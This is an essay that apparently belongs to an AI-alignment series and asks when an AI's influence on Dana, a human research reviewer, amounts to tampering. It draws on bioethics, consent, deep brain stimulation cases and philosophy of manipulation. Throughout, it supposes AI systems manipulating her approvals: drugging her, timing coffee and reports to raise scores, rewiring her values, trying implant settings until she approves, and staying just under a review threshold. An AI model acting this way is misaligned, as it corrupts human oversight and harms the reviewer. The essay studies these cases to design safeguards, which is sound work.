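The philosopher L. A. Paul argues that we can't fully understand some experiences until we have them. Paul (2019) gives the example of a man blind from birth who is considering an operation that would let him see. We can tell him that green will be his favourite colour, but this doesn't teach him what seeing green is like. Paul calls an experience transformative if it gives a person this kind of knowledge and also changes her core preferences or goals. Paul's main example is becoming a parent.

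The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* explains why this is a problem for the usual account of rational choice. On that account, a person compares options by estimating how good each possible outcome would be and how likely it is. How good a transformative outcome would be for her depends largely on what it is like, which she can't know beforehand, so she can't estimate its value. Even if she could, she would need to decide whether to judge it by her present preferences or the ones she would have afterwards.

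*Transformative experience and the principle of informed consent in medicine* (Egerton and Capitelli-McMahon, 2023) concludes that informed consent is "unequal to the task" of guiding choices about transformative experiences. *Transformative experience and informed consent to psychedelic-assisted psychotherapy* (2023) applies the argument to drugs such as psilocybin. Patients can't know in advance what the experience will be like or how it may change their outlook and values, so they can't meet the usual requirement of understanding what they are agreeing to.

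*Transformative Experiences and the Equivocation Objection* replies that knowledge of what an experience is like comes in degrees, so a person might know enough to choose without knowing everything. Harman (2015), in *Transformative Experiences and Reliance on Moral Testimony*, holds that a woman can decide rationally whether to become a mother by relying on what others report about the value of motherhood. An article on a BMJ blog also replies that consent requires people to have the relevant clinical information, understand it and weigh it voluntarily, but has never required them to know who they will become. This seems right as a rule for medicine, since a stricter rule would prevent patients from consenting to many treatments they badly need.

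Dana's case is easier in one respect, because the AI's developers need to know only how she will judge after a treatment, not how she will feel. Researchers could test how the treatment affects other reviewers' judgments, and Dana could read the results before she decided.

The results would help less if the treatment changed her values, because such tests need questions with known answers. She also couldn't rely on people who had already had the treatment, since they would judge it by their new values. The philosophers Dougherty, Horowitz and Sliwa imagine a mystery box that gives everyone who looks inside a good experience that nobody can describe. They think it would be rational to look. But people would review the box just as favorably if it had rewired them to love having looked.

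### Approval beforehand and approval in hindsight

Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, who popularised nudges, proposed testing a nudge by whether the people it steers would judge themselves better off afterwards, if they had all the relevant evidence and could think clearly. *Nudging for changing selves* (Pettigrew, 2022) discusses an objection that Paul and Sunstein later raised. Suppose a man prefers to remain childless, but the government nudges him into adopting. He comes to love the child and is glad of the nudge. The nudge passes the test, even though he came to want a child only because the government steered him into adopting one.

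Tampering can exploit the same weakness. In *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)* (2026), Byrnes notes that a brainwashed person would by definition be happy in hindsight, so people should judge an influence before it happens. Some invented numbers show how little hindsight can reveal. Suppose Dana is equally likely to have had good teaching or brainwashing. If 90% of well-taught people are glad of their teaching and all brainwashed people are glad of their brainwashing, the probability that a glad Dana has had brainwashing is

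1 ÷ (1 + 0.9) ≈ 53%.

Her gladness therefore makes brainwashing slightly more likely. Her regret would be more informative, because it would show that she could still object.

Harman (2009), in *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning*, asks when future gladness is a reason to act. It clearly isn't a reason to take a drug that would lead someone to make terrible choices and be happy with them. We could exclude such cases by counting only reasonable gladness, felt by a future self who is no worse at understanding and evaluating things. But we would then need to know whether the influence had made Dana a worse judge, which is what we were trying to find out. Harman also doubts that reasonable gladness is always enough. A fourteen-year-old should wait until she is older to have a baby, even though, if she had one now, she would love the child and reasonably be glad that it existed.

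Pettigrew shows that asking people both before and after a change can also go wrong. He uses a case in which parenthood would lower the value a man places on his life in general.

| When he judges | Value of remaining childless | Value of being a parent |
|---|---|---|
| Before deciding | 120 | 128 |
| After becoming a parent | 8 | 12 |

He prefers being a parent at both times, so a nudge toward parenthood passes both tests. But if he remained childless, he would have a life he valued at 120, and as a parent he has one he values at only 12. Pettigrew proposes that he instead use a weighted average of the values he holds at different times. If his present self gets three times as much weight as his future self, parenthood is worth

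(¾ × 128) + (¼ × 12) = 99.

Remaining childless is worth 120 because his values wouldn't change, so the nudge is illegitimate. Pettigrew proposes that a nudge is legitimate only if weighted averages of this kind favour it both before and after the nudge.

This works well for the unhappy parent but badly for the rewiring. Suppose Dana now gives her ordinary life a value of 12 and life after the rewiring a value of 0. With the same weights, the average favours the rewiring if she would value her new life at more than 48, because a quarter of 48 is 12. Once she is rewired, her new values get more weight, so the later average favours it too. Pettigrew lets a person ignore a future self whose values are morally abhorrent, but delighting in every research proposal is hardly morally abhorrent. Governments can't choose how much a nudge will delight people, but an AI that could choose how delighted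 Dana would be could make her delight large enough to outweigh any objection she has now.

Approval beforehand is therefore the better test when an AI can influence the approval given afterward. But Dana may turn down a course that would have corrected a prejudice she doesn't know she has. Asking beforehand also protects her less than it seems to if the AI keeps making small requests.

### The pill that changes Gandhi by 1%

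*Schelling fences on slippery slopes* describes a thought experiment in which someone offers Gandhi $1 million to take a pill that would turn him into an unstoppable murderer. He refuses because he doesn't want anyone to die. Then he gets an offer of $1 million to take a pill that would reduce his reluctance to kill by only 1%. He would still be almost a perfect pacifist, and he could give the money to charity, so he accepts.

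Suppose the offer stays open, and Gandhi is always comfortable with becoming up to 5 percentage points less reluctant to kill than he is at that moment. The original Gandhi plans to take five pills, collect $5 million and stop at 95%. But once he is at 95%, he is comfortable with 90%, and at 90% he is comfortable with 85%. After twenty rounds of five pills, he has $100 million and no reluctance to kill. He agreed to every pill, including the last 95, which the original Gandhi would have refused.

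The same thing could happen to Dana. Suppose each adjustment to her implant raises her scores by 0.3 points, and the AI asks her permission every time. Each change seems trivial to the person the previous change produced. After ten of them, she gives a 6 to a proposal she would once have given a 3, which may be enough for the proposal to go ahead.

An approval-directed agent could make this mistake too, because "Dana as she is now" means a different Dana after each adjustment. It has no motive to plan the whole series for the sake of her later scores, but it could still carry out the series one approved step at a time. Byrnes worries that, on a larger scale, an AI with its own goal and a desire to follow social norms might gradually shift those norms toward its goal and regard this as helpful counsel.

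Gandhi's best option may be to commit himself before the first pill. He could swear to take only five, or give his most valuable possessions to a friend with instructions to destroy them if he takes a sixth. He could then collect $5 million and stop, but only if the commitment still restrains him after the pills have changed him. At 95%, he can earn another $5 million by going down to 90%, so he will stop only if he minds losing his possessions more than he wants the money. If the pills also made him care less about his possessions, the threat would weaken with every dose. It would be safer for the friend to lock up the remaining pills, since the friend's values haven't changed.

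Gandhi also can't work out where to stop just by making a commitment. If he would already be dangerous at 97%, he could keep his promise and still take three pills too many. And if the pills made him wiser instead of more violent, the same promise would stop him from improving. Likewise, Dana shouldn't promise to keep her standards close to where they are today, because a good education might change them a lot.

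Taking small steps is sometimes reasonable. The philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit recommended easing into big decisions, as when a couple live together before they marry. They learn something from each step and can still change their minds. Gandhi, however, learns nothing about killing from his pills, and each one weakens the objection that would have made him stop. To guard against this, the AI could describe all ten adjustments to Dana before making any of them and ask whether she accepts the total change.

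### Agreements made in advance

Patients can already use an advance directive to state what treatment they want if they later become unable to decide. Kiener and Douglas suggest something similar, which they call meta-consent, for people like Victor. Before getting the implant, he would agree on how his doctors should handle his later decisions about treatment. He might ask them, for example, not to accept any choice that could end his piano playing until they had discussed it with him several times.

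It is hard to say how far such agreements should bind people. The philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a young Russian socialist who will one day inherit a fortune and fears that it will corrupt him. He tells his wife that if he loses his ideals, she should think of him as having ceased to exist. When he later disagrees with his younger self, she has to decide whose wishes count. Families of people with dementia face a similar choice. If the illness has made someone a different person, holding her to an old directive is like holding her to a stranger's wishes. People may also be unable to sign away some rights, such as the right to withdraw consent to an intrusion into their bodies.

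Most of this difficulty disappears if Dana's directive covers only what the AI does with her ratings. She could write that if her average score rises by more than a point within a month of starting any treatment, the AI must ignore her approvals until a colleague has reviewed the same proposals. The later Dana could keep her implant and live as she liked, losing only her influence over the AI until the review was done.

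Such a directive would still be crude. It would flag both an antidepressant that had cured Dana of excessive harshness and a drug that made her like everything, and the colleague would have to tell them apart. It would also cover only the changes she had thought of. An AI that knew the limit could stay under it by raising her scores by 0.9 points and waiting a month before raising them again.

### Persuading Dana to consent

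Dana can't consent to anything until someone describes it to her, and the description can influence her too. Suppose the AI wants her to accept an implant. It could ask when she is tired, or tell her about three delighted patients and leave out seven who regretted the operation. It could also give her a report that is accurate but begins and ends with the hopeful news. Bioethicists are unsure how far this last technique undermines consent.

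If an influence were legitimate only when Dana had consented to it, the AI would need her consent before it tried to persuade her to have the implant. But asking for her consent would also influence her, so the AI would first need her consent to ask, and so on forever. Having an independent doctor seek her consent would remove the AI's conflict of interest, but the doctor's explanation would also influence her.

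The regress stops only if some influences are legitimate without consent. A fair account of what the implant would do is a good candidate, for the same reasons that a sound argument doesn't require consent. Dana's agreement to the implant is then no more trustworthy than the account that led her to agree.

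## Does it matter whether the change can be stopped or undone?

Dana will sometimes agree to an influence because someone explained it badly. Her mistake would matter less if she could undo its effects, which is one reason people worry less about coffee than about brain surgery. Perhaps an influence is legitimate as long as it can be reversed, and tampering otherwise.

But people use "reversible" to mean three different things: that the effect wears off, that Dana can stop the process while it is running, or that she would still want to stop it if it were going badly. An influence can have some of these features and lack others.

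| Influence | Does the effect wear off? | Can Dana stop it partway? | Would she still want to stop it if it made her reviews worse? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cup of coffee | Yes, within hours | No, once she has drunk it | Yes |
| Course of study | Mostly not | Yes | Usually |
| Mood implant with a switch she controls | Mostly | Yes | Perhaps not, if it keeps her content |
| Rewiring | No | No | No |

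Doctors often call deep brain stimulation reversible, and give this as a reason to prefer it to surgery that destroys a small area of the brain. Critics reply that inserting the electrodes scars brain tissue, and that some benefits have persisted without the current in patients who had received it for more than four and a half years. Pugh (2019), in *No going back?*, accepts both points but notes that many of the treatment's important effects still depend on the current. Patients can therefore control when those effects occur, whereas they can't choose when a temporary condition such as a common cold ends. Pugh calls this control "full-blooded" reversibility.

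Pugh thinks being able to switch a treatment off matters more for a patient's autonomy than for her well-being. For her well-being, a lasting cure is better than an equally good one that needs a device to maintain it. But a patient who can switch her treatment off can try it before committing to it, and can stop if a side effect she had accepted as a risk occurs.

It also matters who can stop the change. Patients can stop taking a drug at any time or disregard what they learned in therapy, but they largely depend on a doctor to adjust a stimulator, as Leentjens, Horstkötter and de Wert (2017) point out in *Ethische overwegingen bij de behandeling van psychiatrische aandoeningen met diepe hersenstimulatie*. If the AI controlled Dana's implant, the effects would be just as temporary, but she would have no say in when they ended.

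### Three ways to come to love jazz

Nora Ammann, who writes about AI alignment, centres her account of legitimate value change on the power to stop or redirect the change. In *The Value Change Problem (sequence)*, she treats legitimacy as depending on how someone's values changed rather than on whether the new values are good, so she doesn't have to choose between the person's old and new standards.

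Ammann compares three people who come to love jazz. One of them, Daniel, finds it so boring that he falls asleep at a concert, but he suspects he is missing something. He spends weeks listening attentively and going to more concerts, and eventually he loves it. Another, Elsa, joins a cult that venerates jazz and uses psychological techniques and drugs to make its members love it too. She may have freely chosen to attend the first few meetings, but the cult's methods then undermined her ability to resist.

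Daniel and Elsa end up with the same taste, so the result can't explain why only Elsa's change seems wrong. Ammann argues that the difference is that Daniel directed his own change and could "course-correct" at any point by slowing, stopping or redirecting it.

Finley had no particular opinion of jazz until a recommender system started showing them videos about it. Within weeks, Finley was obsessed. Finley didn't set out to appreciate jazz, as Daniel did. The company designed the system largely to make money, and such systems can encourage compulsive viewing. But nobody coerced Finley, who could have closed the app. Ammann finds this case neither clearly legitimate nor clearly illegitimate. She concedes that self-determination doesn't settle every case, calls her account a starting point, and wants to test it on parenting and education.

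Elsa's case also shows why being free to leave isn't enough. In the earlier example of the ten-session course, Dana had a 20% chance of dropping a bad method at each session and a 2% chance of dropping a good one, so a method she adopted was 88% likely to be good. Now suppose that each session also halves her chance of leaving, whichever method she is learning. The probability that she completes a bad course is

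0.8 × 0.9 × 0.95 × … ≈ 65%,

and the probability that she completes a good one is about 96%. If she adopts the method, the probability that it is good is now only 0.96 ÷ (0.96 + 0.65) ≈ 60%. She could have walked out of any of the ten sessions, but the fact that she stayed is weak evidence that the method is good.

Readers raised several objections to Ammann's account. One reader thought that cults were a poor example because they lose nearly all their recruits, and that people exaggerate how bad changes in values are. When we join a new social group, we first pretend to share its values and then come to hold them. This is a problem for Ammann's account because people seldom direct this process or even notice it. If Dana gradually picked up her new colleagues' standards, few people would call it tampering.

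Another reader suggested that some changes may be like crossing a hanging bridge, where it is dangerous to stop halfway. A person would endorse such a change both now and if they knew more, but couldn't safely interrupt it. The reader thought a change like this could be acceptable even if it was illegitimate. Ammann replied that her standard would indeed forbid some good changes, such as pressing a button that instantly made everyone peaceful. But she doubted that we could know what a better-informed version of someone would accept, or that there would be only one such version. She would rather miss some good changes than risk much worse ones.

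That caution makes sense for a button that alters everyone's values, but it would be excessive for coffee. Dana can't stop a cup of coffee from working once she has drunk it, but she knows from long experience what it will do. She needs to be able to stop or undo a change mainly when she can't predict where it will lead.

### The harm of keeping Dana as she is

Ammann thinks AI systems should also avoid preventing legitimate changes in people's values. A society that stopped its members from taking up pursuits that might change them would be oppressive, even if it never altered anyone's mind. Drawing on John Stuart Mill's argument for liberty, Ammann says people should protect their ability to change their minds because they have often been wrong about what is valuable.

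An AI could prevent such changes without intending to. The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen describes value collapse, in which people replace a rich value with a simple measure of it. They then focus on what the measure counts, so they become less likely to notice what it leaves out. Schools that concentrate on grades, for example, may overlook curiosity. Ammann expects AI to intensify this. A human recruiter might meet an unusual applicant and realise that the company has been looking for the wrong qualities. An AI that screens applications by the company's existing criteria would reject that applicant before anyone could learn from meeting them.

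The same could happen to Dana if the AI showed her only proposals that met her current criteria. She would never see the strange proposal that would have taught her to look for something new. There would be no effect on her to undo, and her ratings might stay high for years, even though the AI had kept her from learning. An approval-directed agent could easily make this mistake.

One reader rejected Ammann's premise that our values should be open to change. The reader thought that we want our most basic values never to change, and that what Ammann calls value change affects only our views about how to serve them. This disagreement matters little for most of Dana's reviews, because learning to recognise good research helps her serve the values she already has. Either view therefore gives the AI a reason not to obstruct that learning.

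### Undoing the effect and undoing the decision

Education shows that an influence can be legitimate without being reversible. Once Dana understands why small samples mislead, she can't decide to stop understanding it. We want the lesson to last, and we wouldn't trust her reviews more if it wore off.

An influence can also be tampering even though it wears off completely. Suppose the AI gives Dana a euphoric drug that adds 4 points to her scores, and that this effect halves every two hours. A proposal needs a 7 to go ahead, and the AI's proposal deserves a 5. Just after taking the drug, she gives it a 9 and signs the approval. Twelve hours later, the drug adds only

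4 ÷ 2⁶ ≈ 0.06 points,

so she would now reject the proposal. The drug has left no trace in her, but her signature still stands.

Undoing an effect on Dana is therefore different from undoing a decision she made under that effect. A waiting period would help with the decision. If her approval counted only once she had confirmed it the next day, the AI would gain nothing from drugging her unless it did so again. But the wait would have to outlast the drug, and the work couldn't start in the meantime. If the proposal was for a trial on volunteers and someone had already injected them, Dana could withdraw her signature but not undo the injections. And if the AI had already learned from her rating of 9, deleting the rating wouldn't undo that learning.

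A waiting period also relies on Dana being willing to change her mind. After the rewiring, she would never withdraw her approval, even if she had a year to do so.

### The patient who had to choose between two states

Doctors in the Netherlands had to decide in which mental state a patient should make a decision. *Manipulation of mental competence* (Leentjens, Visser-Vandewalle and colleagues, 2004) describes a 62-year-old man with advanced Parkinson's disease whose deep brain stimulation made him manic three years after it began. He had delusions of grandeur, behaved chaotically, ran up serious debts and was no longer competent to make decisions. A mood-stabilising drug didn't help.

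When his doctors adjusted the stimulation, his insight and judgment returned, but his Parkinson's symptoms became so severe that he couldn't leave his bed. Leentjens and colleagues explain in their 2017 account that the range of usable settings had narrowed as his disease progressed. Eventually no setting left him both lucid and able to move reasonably well.

He could live in a nursing home, clear-headed but severely disabled, or on a psychiatric ward, manic but able to move about and manage everyday tasks. After a thorough ethical evaluation, the doctors let him decide while the stimulation was off. He chose stimulation and the mania that came with it, and was legally committed to a long-stay psychiatric ward, as he wished.

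The doctors gave authority to his unstimulated state because he was competent in it, even though he had been living in the stimulated one. They didn't have to decide that it was his true self. *On/Off-Discrepancies in medical decision-making* (Meier and D'Sa, 2025) sets out the test of competence used in England and Wales. A patient lacks competence only if an impairment of the mind or brain makes him unable to understand, retain or weigh the relevant information, or to communicate a decision. The test assesses his ability to decide, not what he decides, so a lucid man can pass it and then choose to be manic.

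He also knew what he was choosing, because he had lived through both states. Pugh attributes this advantage to the ability to turn stimulation on and off.

In *Stimulating brains, altering minds*, Glannon finds no obvious sign that the patient's misery at being bedridden distorted his choice of brain stimulation, and adds that even if he was mildly depressed or desperate, that wouldn't show he was incompetent. Glannon is more concerned that the patient autonomously chose something that would leave him unable to reconsider. The choice resembles an advance directive for dementia, but he would lose his competence at once instead of gradually, and doctors could restore it by switching off the current. Glannon concludes that they should later offer to switch it off and ask him again, unless he had refused such checks while competent.

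Glannon's proposal would let the man change course even though he couldn't be relied on to do so while manic, because his doctors would bring back the state in which he could judge. Dana could arrange the same checks before getting an implant, in case it made her too content to ask for them later.

Some philosophers have questioned whether competence is all that matters. *Authenticity and autonomy in deep-brain stimulation* (2014) describes Felicitas Kraemer's view that we should respect both a patient's competence and authenticity, and that the two can conflict. Kraemer thought authenticity mattered more than autonomy in one patient's decision. In *The foundational role of autonomy for brain-computer interfaces*, Richter (2026) calls such readings somewhat speculative because Kraemer's conclusions rest on one patient's testimony.

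Another competent patient might have chosen the nursing home. Glannon contrasts the man with Sigmund Freud, who had painful mouth cancer for years but refused anything stronger than aspirin until the very end, because he wanted to think clearly. Either choice can be reasonable when it concerns the patient's own life.

Dana, too, might reasonably accept a treatment that relieved her suffering but made her a worse reviewer. The Dutch doctors respected the man's decision to become manic, but they didn't treat his manic judgment as competent. Similarly, the AI's developers could respect Dana's choice of treatment but stop using her ratings as guidance.

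### When Dana is competent in both states

The Dutch doctors' patient was competent in only one state. Meier and D'Sa consider a harder case, in which a patient is competent both with and without stimulation but gives different answers. In their fictional example, Ruth's implant controls her Parkinson's disease but lowers her mood. She has bowel cancer and must choose between a simple operation that would make her more comfortable and a difficult one that might remove the cancer. She can't face the difficult operation with the implant on, but feels able to manage it with the implant off.

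Meier and D'Sa recommend that doctors offer to ask such patients twice, once in each state. If the answers match, doctors need not investigate further. If they differ, doctors could follow the answer from the patient's usual state, but that state may change after the operation. They could follow her latest answer, but she may have given it in a state she is rarely in. Following her earliest answer would give her the least time to think. They could also redesign the treatments until she preferred the same one in both states, but this might leave her little real choice.

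The most informative method is to record the patient's reasons with the stimulation on and with it off, then show her each set in the opposite state. But she is always in one state or the other when she reads them, so she can never compare them from a neutral point of view. Switching the device off doesn't fully restore her earlier self either, because she remembers what happened while it was on. Meier and D'Sa don't name a best method, and they insist that a competent patient may refuse any adjustment to the device.

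If Dana agreed, researchers could have her score the same proposals with her implant on and off and write down her reasons. Suppose she rejects a proposal only when the implant is off, because she has found an error in the proposal's calculations. A colleague can check for the error, but can't check which version of Dana is right about how much risk to volunteers is acceptable.

The method has practical limits too. Meier and D'Sa would also use it for short-acting drugs such as methylphenidate, a treatment for attention deficit disorder, but not for drugs that take weeks to leave the body. They warn that it is less suitable for implants that treat psychiatric illness, because switching one off could cause extreme distress or put the patient in danger. Dana's mood implant is one of these. If switching it off brought back a severe depression, she might reject every proposal, and we would learn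 little about the work from her answers.

Whatever rule decides which answer counts, people need to fix it before Dana sees a proposal, and the AI must not be able to choose. Suppose a bad proposal has a 10% chance of winning her approval at any one setting of her implant, independently of the others. If the AI could try ten settings and keep the best result, its chance of getting at least one approval would be

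1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65%.

Each setting might be harmless and easy to undo, and Dana might be competent at all ten. The AI would still have won her approval by searching for a version of her that would give it.

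## Does it matter who starts the influence and what they aim at?

When an AI tries ten implant settings and keeps the one that wins approval, the search spoils the approval, even though every setting may be harmless. The same can be true of coffee. Suppose Dana drinks a cup before a review in each of the following situations.

| Setting | Who starts it? | What determines when she gets coffee? |
|---|---|---|
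| Dana makes it herself | Dana | Her wish for coffee |
| She asks the AI to order it | Dana | Her request |
| The AI offers it because she looks tired | The AI | How tired she is |
| The AI has found that coffee raises its scores, and times its reports to match | The AI | The score it expects |

The caffeine works the same way in all four settings, and in each of them Dana may enjoy the coffee and the AI may get a higher score. So neither the caffeine's effect nor who benefits distinguishes the settings. Knowing who started the influence doesn't help much either. The AI starts it in the last two settings, but only the last looks like tampering. Dana can also start an influence and leave the important choice to the AI, for instance by telling it to order coffee whenever it thinks she needs some.

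The last two settings differ in what the AI optimised its choice for. We could tell them apart if coffee still woke Dana up but lowered the AI's scores because she caught more errors. An AI responding to her tiredness would keep offering coffee, while one responding to its scores would stop.

On a single review, this may change nothing. If Dana would have drunk the same cup at the same time anyway, she gives the same rating. The difference builds up when the AI makes many small choices. Suppose ten features of a review, such as the hour, the coffee and the order of the charts, each raise or lower her score by 0.3 points. If chance sets them, they mostly cancel out, and their total has a standard deviation of only

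0.3 × √10 ≈ 0.95 points.

By chance, all ten would favour the AI in about one review in a thousand. An AI that set them itself could add 3 points every time, even though Dana would have no reason to object to any one of them. Something always influences a reviewer, but chance influences don't consistently favour the AI.

### Being shaped by an agent or by circumstances

Philosophers have long disagreed about whether it matters that another agent, rather than circumstance, shaped what someone does. Most of them are interested in this because they want to know whether people can be morally responsible in a deterministic universe, where the past and the laws of nature allow only one future. De Marco and Cyr survey the main arguments in *Manipulation Cases in Free Will and Moral Responsibility, Part 1*.

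Derk Pereboom describes four ways Professor Plum might come to kill White. In the first, neuroscientists press a button just before Plum considers the matter, which makes his reasoning strongly egoistic. In the second, they programmed him long before to reason that way. In the third, he grew up in a society that taught him egoism. In the fourth, he became egoistic through ordinary causes, with no manipulator. Pereboom thinks Plum isn't responsible in the first case, and he sees no relevant difference between any case and the next. If he is right, Plum isn't responsible in the fourth case either, and neither is anyone else in a deterministic universe.

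Michael McKenna runs the argument in reverse, starting with the ordinary case. He argues that an open-minded person has no decisive reason to deny that Plum is responsible there, and so should stay undecided. If neighbouring cases really are alike, that person should also stay undecided about the button. *Direct Manipulation Undermines Intentional Agency (Not Just Free Agency)* (2025) instead treats the button as a special case, because it damages Plum's ability to act intentionally at all. Unlike Pereboom, Harry Frankfurt held that how freely someone acts doesn't depend on the origin of the conditions that led to the choice.

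Dana might be too lenient because the AI stimulated her brain before a review, because her laboratory has a culture of approving everything, or because she is easygoing. She would be an equally poor judge in each case, so Frankfurt's view seems right about the value of a single rating. But developers also use her ratings to train the AI. Whatever the cause of her leniency, training rewards some poor proposals. If the AI caused it, training also rewards what the AI did to her, so the AI learns to do it again.

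Alfred Mele's cases suggest that a person's history matters to responsibility. Chuck enjoyed torturing animals when he was young, freely set out to rid himself of his remaining reluctance, and grew up to be a killer. Sally was one of the kindest people on Earth until psychologists erased her values one night and implanted Chuck's. The next day she reflected on a new desire to kill her neighbour, found that it fit her new values, and killed him. Chuck and Sally reasoned in similar ways when they killed, but many people blame only Chuck. On historical accounts, this is because Sally acquired her values in a way that bypassed her capacity to assess and endorse them.

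These accounts give developers a reason to ask how Dana got her standards. Developers can't check most of her verdicts directly, so they rely partly on her having formed those standards over years in which some of the proposals she approved worked and others failed. Standards she acquired overnight would have no such record, even if they were good.

A victim of this kind of change can still reason well. Cyr (2019), in *Manipulation and Moral Responsibility*, describes Beth, a talented student whose professor wants her to give up her hobbies and study all the time. When persuasion fails, the professor has neuroscientists secretly make her care more about school. Beth then weighs the reasons for and against a camping trip and decides to stay and study. If an AI made Dana care more about novelty and less about safety, she too could weigh every proposal carefully, but doing so would not correct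 the change in her priorities.

### Does there have to be a manipulator?

In a variation on Mele's case of Sally, a strange electromagnetic storm, rather than a team of psychologists, gives a kind woman called Natalie a killer's values while she sleeps. Many people think Natalie is no more responsible than Sally, and a historical account can explain why, since a storm can bypass her capacities just as psychologists can.

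Mele's case of Ernie is harder for such accounts. A goddess who can predict the future creates him as a fertilised egg so that he will perform a particular action thirty years later. Many people doubt that Ernie is fully responsible for that action, but the goddess didn't bypass his capacities, because he had none when she created him. Some philosophers conclude that he is less responsible because another agent planned the action. *On the manipulator-focused response to manipulation cases* (De Marco and Cyr, 2024) examines several theories of this kind.

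Gideon Yaffe's theory is the most useful for Dana's case. Yaffe compares someone whose captor conditions him to be docile with someone whom bad luck conditions in the same way. If the unlucky person starts to become rebellious, nothing stops him, but a captor who notices the same change in his captive makes him docile again. Likewise, if Dana had become too lenient by chance, one disastrous study might make her strict again. An AI that was keeping her lenient would detect the fall in the scores she gives and look for a way to raise them, so bad results would no longer correct her leniency.

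De Marco and Cyr object that a manipulator doesn't need to keep watch. If the psychologists had died right after operating on Sally, she would seem just as unfree. Watching isn't enough to remove responsibility either. In Frankfurt's famous case, a neuroscientist monitors a man's brain and will intervene if he is about to make the wrong choice. The man makes the right one unprompted, so the neuroscientist does nothing. Many philosophers think the man is responsible for his choice, although he couldn't have chosen otherwise.

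Dana's approval can be worthless in such a case even when she is fully responsible for it. In the earlier example, she approved 55 of 100 proposals when rested, and 82% of those were good. Now suppose the AI will drug her whenever she is about to reject something. It does nothing in the 55 reviews where she approves on her own, and drugs her into approving the other 45 proposals. All 100 now have her approval, but only half are good. Unless the developers know when the AI drugged her, her approval doesn't help them tell good proposals from bad ones.

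An accidental influence can damage a single judgment as much as a deliberate one. In one of De Marco and Cyr's variations, psychologists go to the wrong address and operate on Sally by mistake. In another, a man is driving a machine that can alter people's values when a coffee cup falls on its button while it is pointing at a woman asleep on a passing bus. She wakes up with new values and kills her neighbour. Nobody meant either woman to do what she did, but De Marco and Cyr expect that people who excuse the original Sally will excuse these two women too. If a drug that the AI had meant for another reviewer ended up in Dana's cup, her approval would be just as useless as if the AI had drugged her on purpose.

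A mild influence can also make someone's judgment less reliable while leaving them responsible for their choices. Mele imagines Carl, who has sworn off snacks for six months. About once a day, a manipulator flashes a subliminal message that makes him want one, and he gives in about 5% of the time. Mele finds it implausible that Carl's responsibility for eating the snack depends on whether the urge came from the manipulator or arose normally. Even if he is right, an AI that could give Dana a similar urge to approve proposals would lead her to pass 5 of every 100 bad ones she would otherwise have rejected. The developers would want to know about that regardless of how responsible she was.

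### Do people care about the manipulator's aim?

Murray and Lombrozo (2017), in *Effects of Manipulation on Attributions of Causation, Free Will, and Moral Responsibility*, ran seven experiments to test which features of manipulation make people excuse its victim. In one of their six stories, a tourist at the top of a skyscraper drops something into a businessman's coffee. The businessman jumps up, knocks over the table and kills a man. Participants rated the businessman's responsibility on a seven-point scale.

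The manipulator's aim made a modest difference. Across the six stories, when the manipulated person meant to cause the death, his average rating was 5.44 if the manipulator had only foreseen the death and 4.87 if the manipulator had also intended it. The method mattered more in another experiment, where the manipulator always intended the death. The average rating was 5.42 if the manipulator had only changed the person's surroundings and 3.63 if the manipulator had bypassed the person's reasoning. In an example of the first method, the tourist drops a nut that splashes hot coffee on a businessman who would rather kill someone than be scalded. In an example of the second, the tourist drops a pill that makes the businessman want to kill.

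The modest effect of aims may not be specific to manipulation. The manipulator's rating also fell by a similar amount when the victim intended the death, so people may divide responsibility among everyone who wanted the outcome. Only bypassing affected the victim's rating much more than the victim's intentions affected the manipulator's. De Marco and Cyr caution that the drug in the stories changes the businessman far more than a splash of coffee does, and that the size of the change could explain part of the difference.

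Participants were judging blame, but a developer who relies on Dana needs to know whether an AI is choosing its influences for their effect on her approval, because such an AI will keep finding new ways to influence her.

### Looking for signs of the aim

The philosopher Marcela Herdova lists signs that one person has become another's tool. One is that the victim would have acted differently if the manipulator had wanted them to. In *Optimisation in manipulating humans*, the AI researcher Stuart Armstrong considers using a similar sign to detect an AI that changes people's values. If an AI works hard to give someone particular values, a small change in the AI's goal should lead it to give that person different ones.

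Suppose an AI earns points for producing whichever kind of research Dana wants. It can earn 6 points if she wants malaria research and 5 if she wants battery research. Its designers then double the points for battery research to 10. If the AI can't affect what Dana wants, this doesn't change its behavior, because it still does the best work it can on whatever she prefers. If it can affect what she wants, it makes her want malaria research under the original scoring and battery research under the new one. Her values then depend on an arbitrary detail of the AI's scoring, which is a sign that it is manipulating her. A fair statistics course wouldn't show this sign, because it would teach her the same things whatever the AI stood to gain.

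Armstrong also explains why the idea fails. The AI could turn Dana into a yes-man who agrees to anything it suggests, rather than an "engineered fanatic" for malaria or batteries. A yes-man would be useful to the AI under either scoring, so it would change her in the same way both times, and a researcher comparing the two would see nothing suspicious. The method therefore misses the rewiring, the clearest case of tampering on Dana's list.

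*Value learners & wireheading* offers a simpler check of the AI's design, not its past actions. The example is an AI that flags every 9 in a collection of handwritten digits and learns from people's corrections. The check is whether this AI would expect to gain by pressing a magic button that rewrites human brains. If it rates its actions by the standards people will teach it later, it may well gain, since it could make people teach it standards that are easy to meet. The design is then faulty, even though the AI has no such button. The proposed remedy is to have the AI plan as if its actions couldn't affect what people teach it.

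The imaginary button is useful because an AI's weakness can hide a bad motive. In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) note that a system with little power over people will probably have little incentive to change them, because doing so would be too hard to be worthwhile. Imagining the button lets designers look for the motive before the AI has the means to act on it.

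The AI that times Dana's coffee to raise its scores would press the button. An approval-directed agent wouldn't, provided it correctly predicts that Dana, as she is now, would be horrified. Such an agent could still be unsafe, though, because it might win her approval with a misleading description of a plan. An AI that isn't seeking approval could also have a reason to press the button. If its only goal were to cure malaria and Dana's objections were holding up a trial, pressing the button would remove those objections.

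### Informing Dana without caring what she concludes

Perhaps the AI should tell Dana whatever is relevant and have no preference about what she ends up wanting. In *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*, Byrnes finds a lot to like in this proposal. It fits the ordinary idea of manipulation, which he thinks depends on tracing an action back to someone's will. If Bob lies to you about what a button does and you press it, people feel that Bob really pressed it. If the AI informed Dana without trying to move her in any direction, her conclusions would seem to be her own.

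Byrnes nevertheless rejects the proposal, because he doesn't think an AI can explain something new and unintuitive without caring whether the listener understands it. He wants advanced AI to discover important truths, especially about AI safety, and explain them to people. For that, it should be like a disagreeable nerd who notices where people are confused and keeps looking for a clearer explanation. Such an AI is optimising for a change in someone's mind. Even if it aims to change only what that person believes, those beliefs affect what the person wants.

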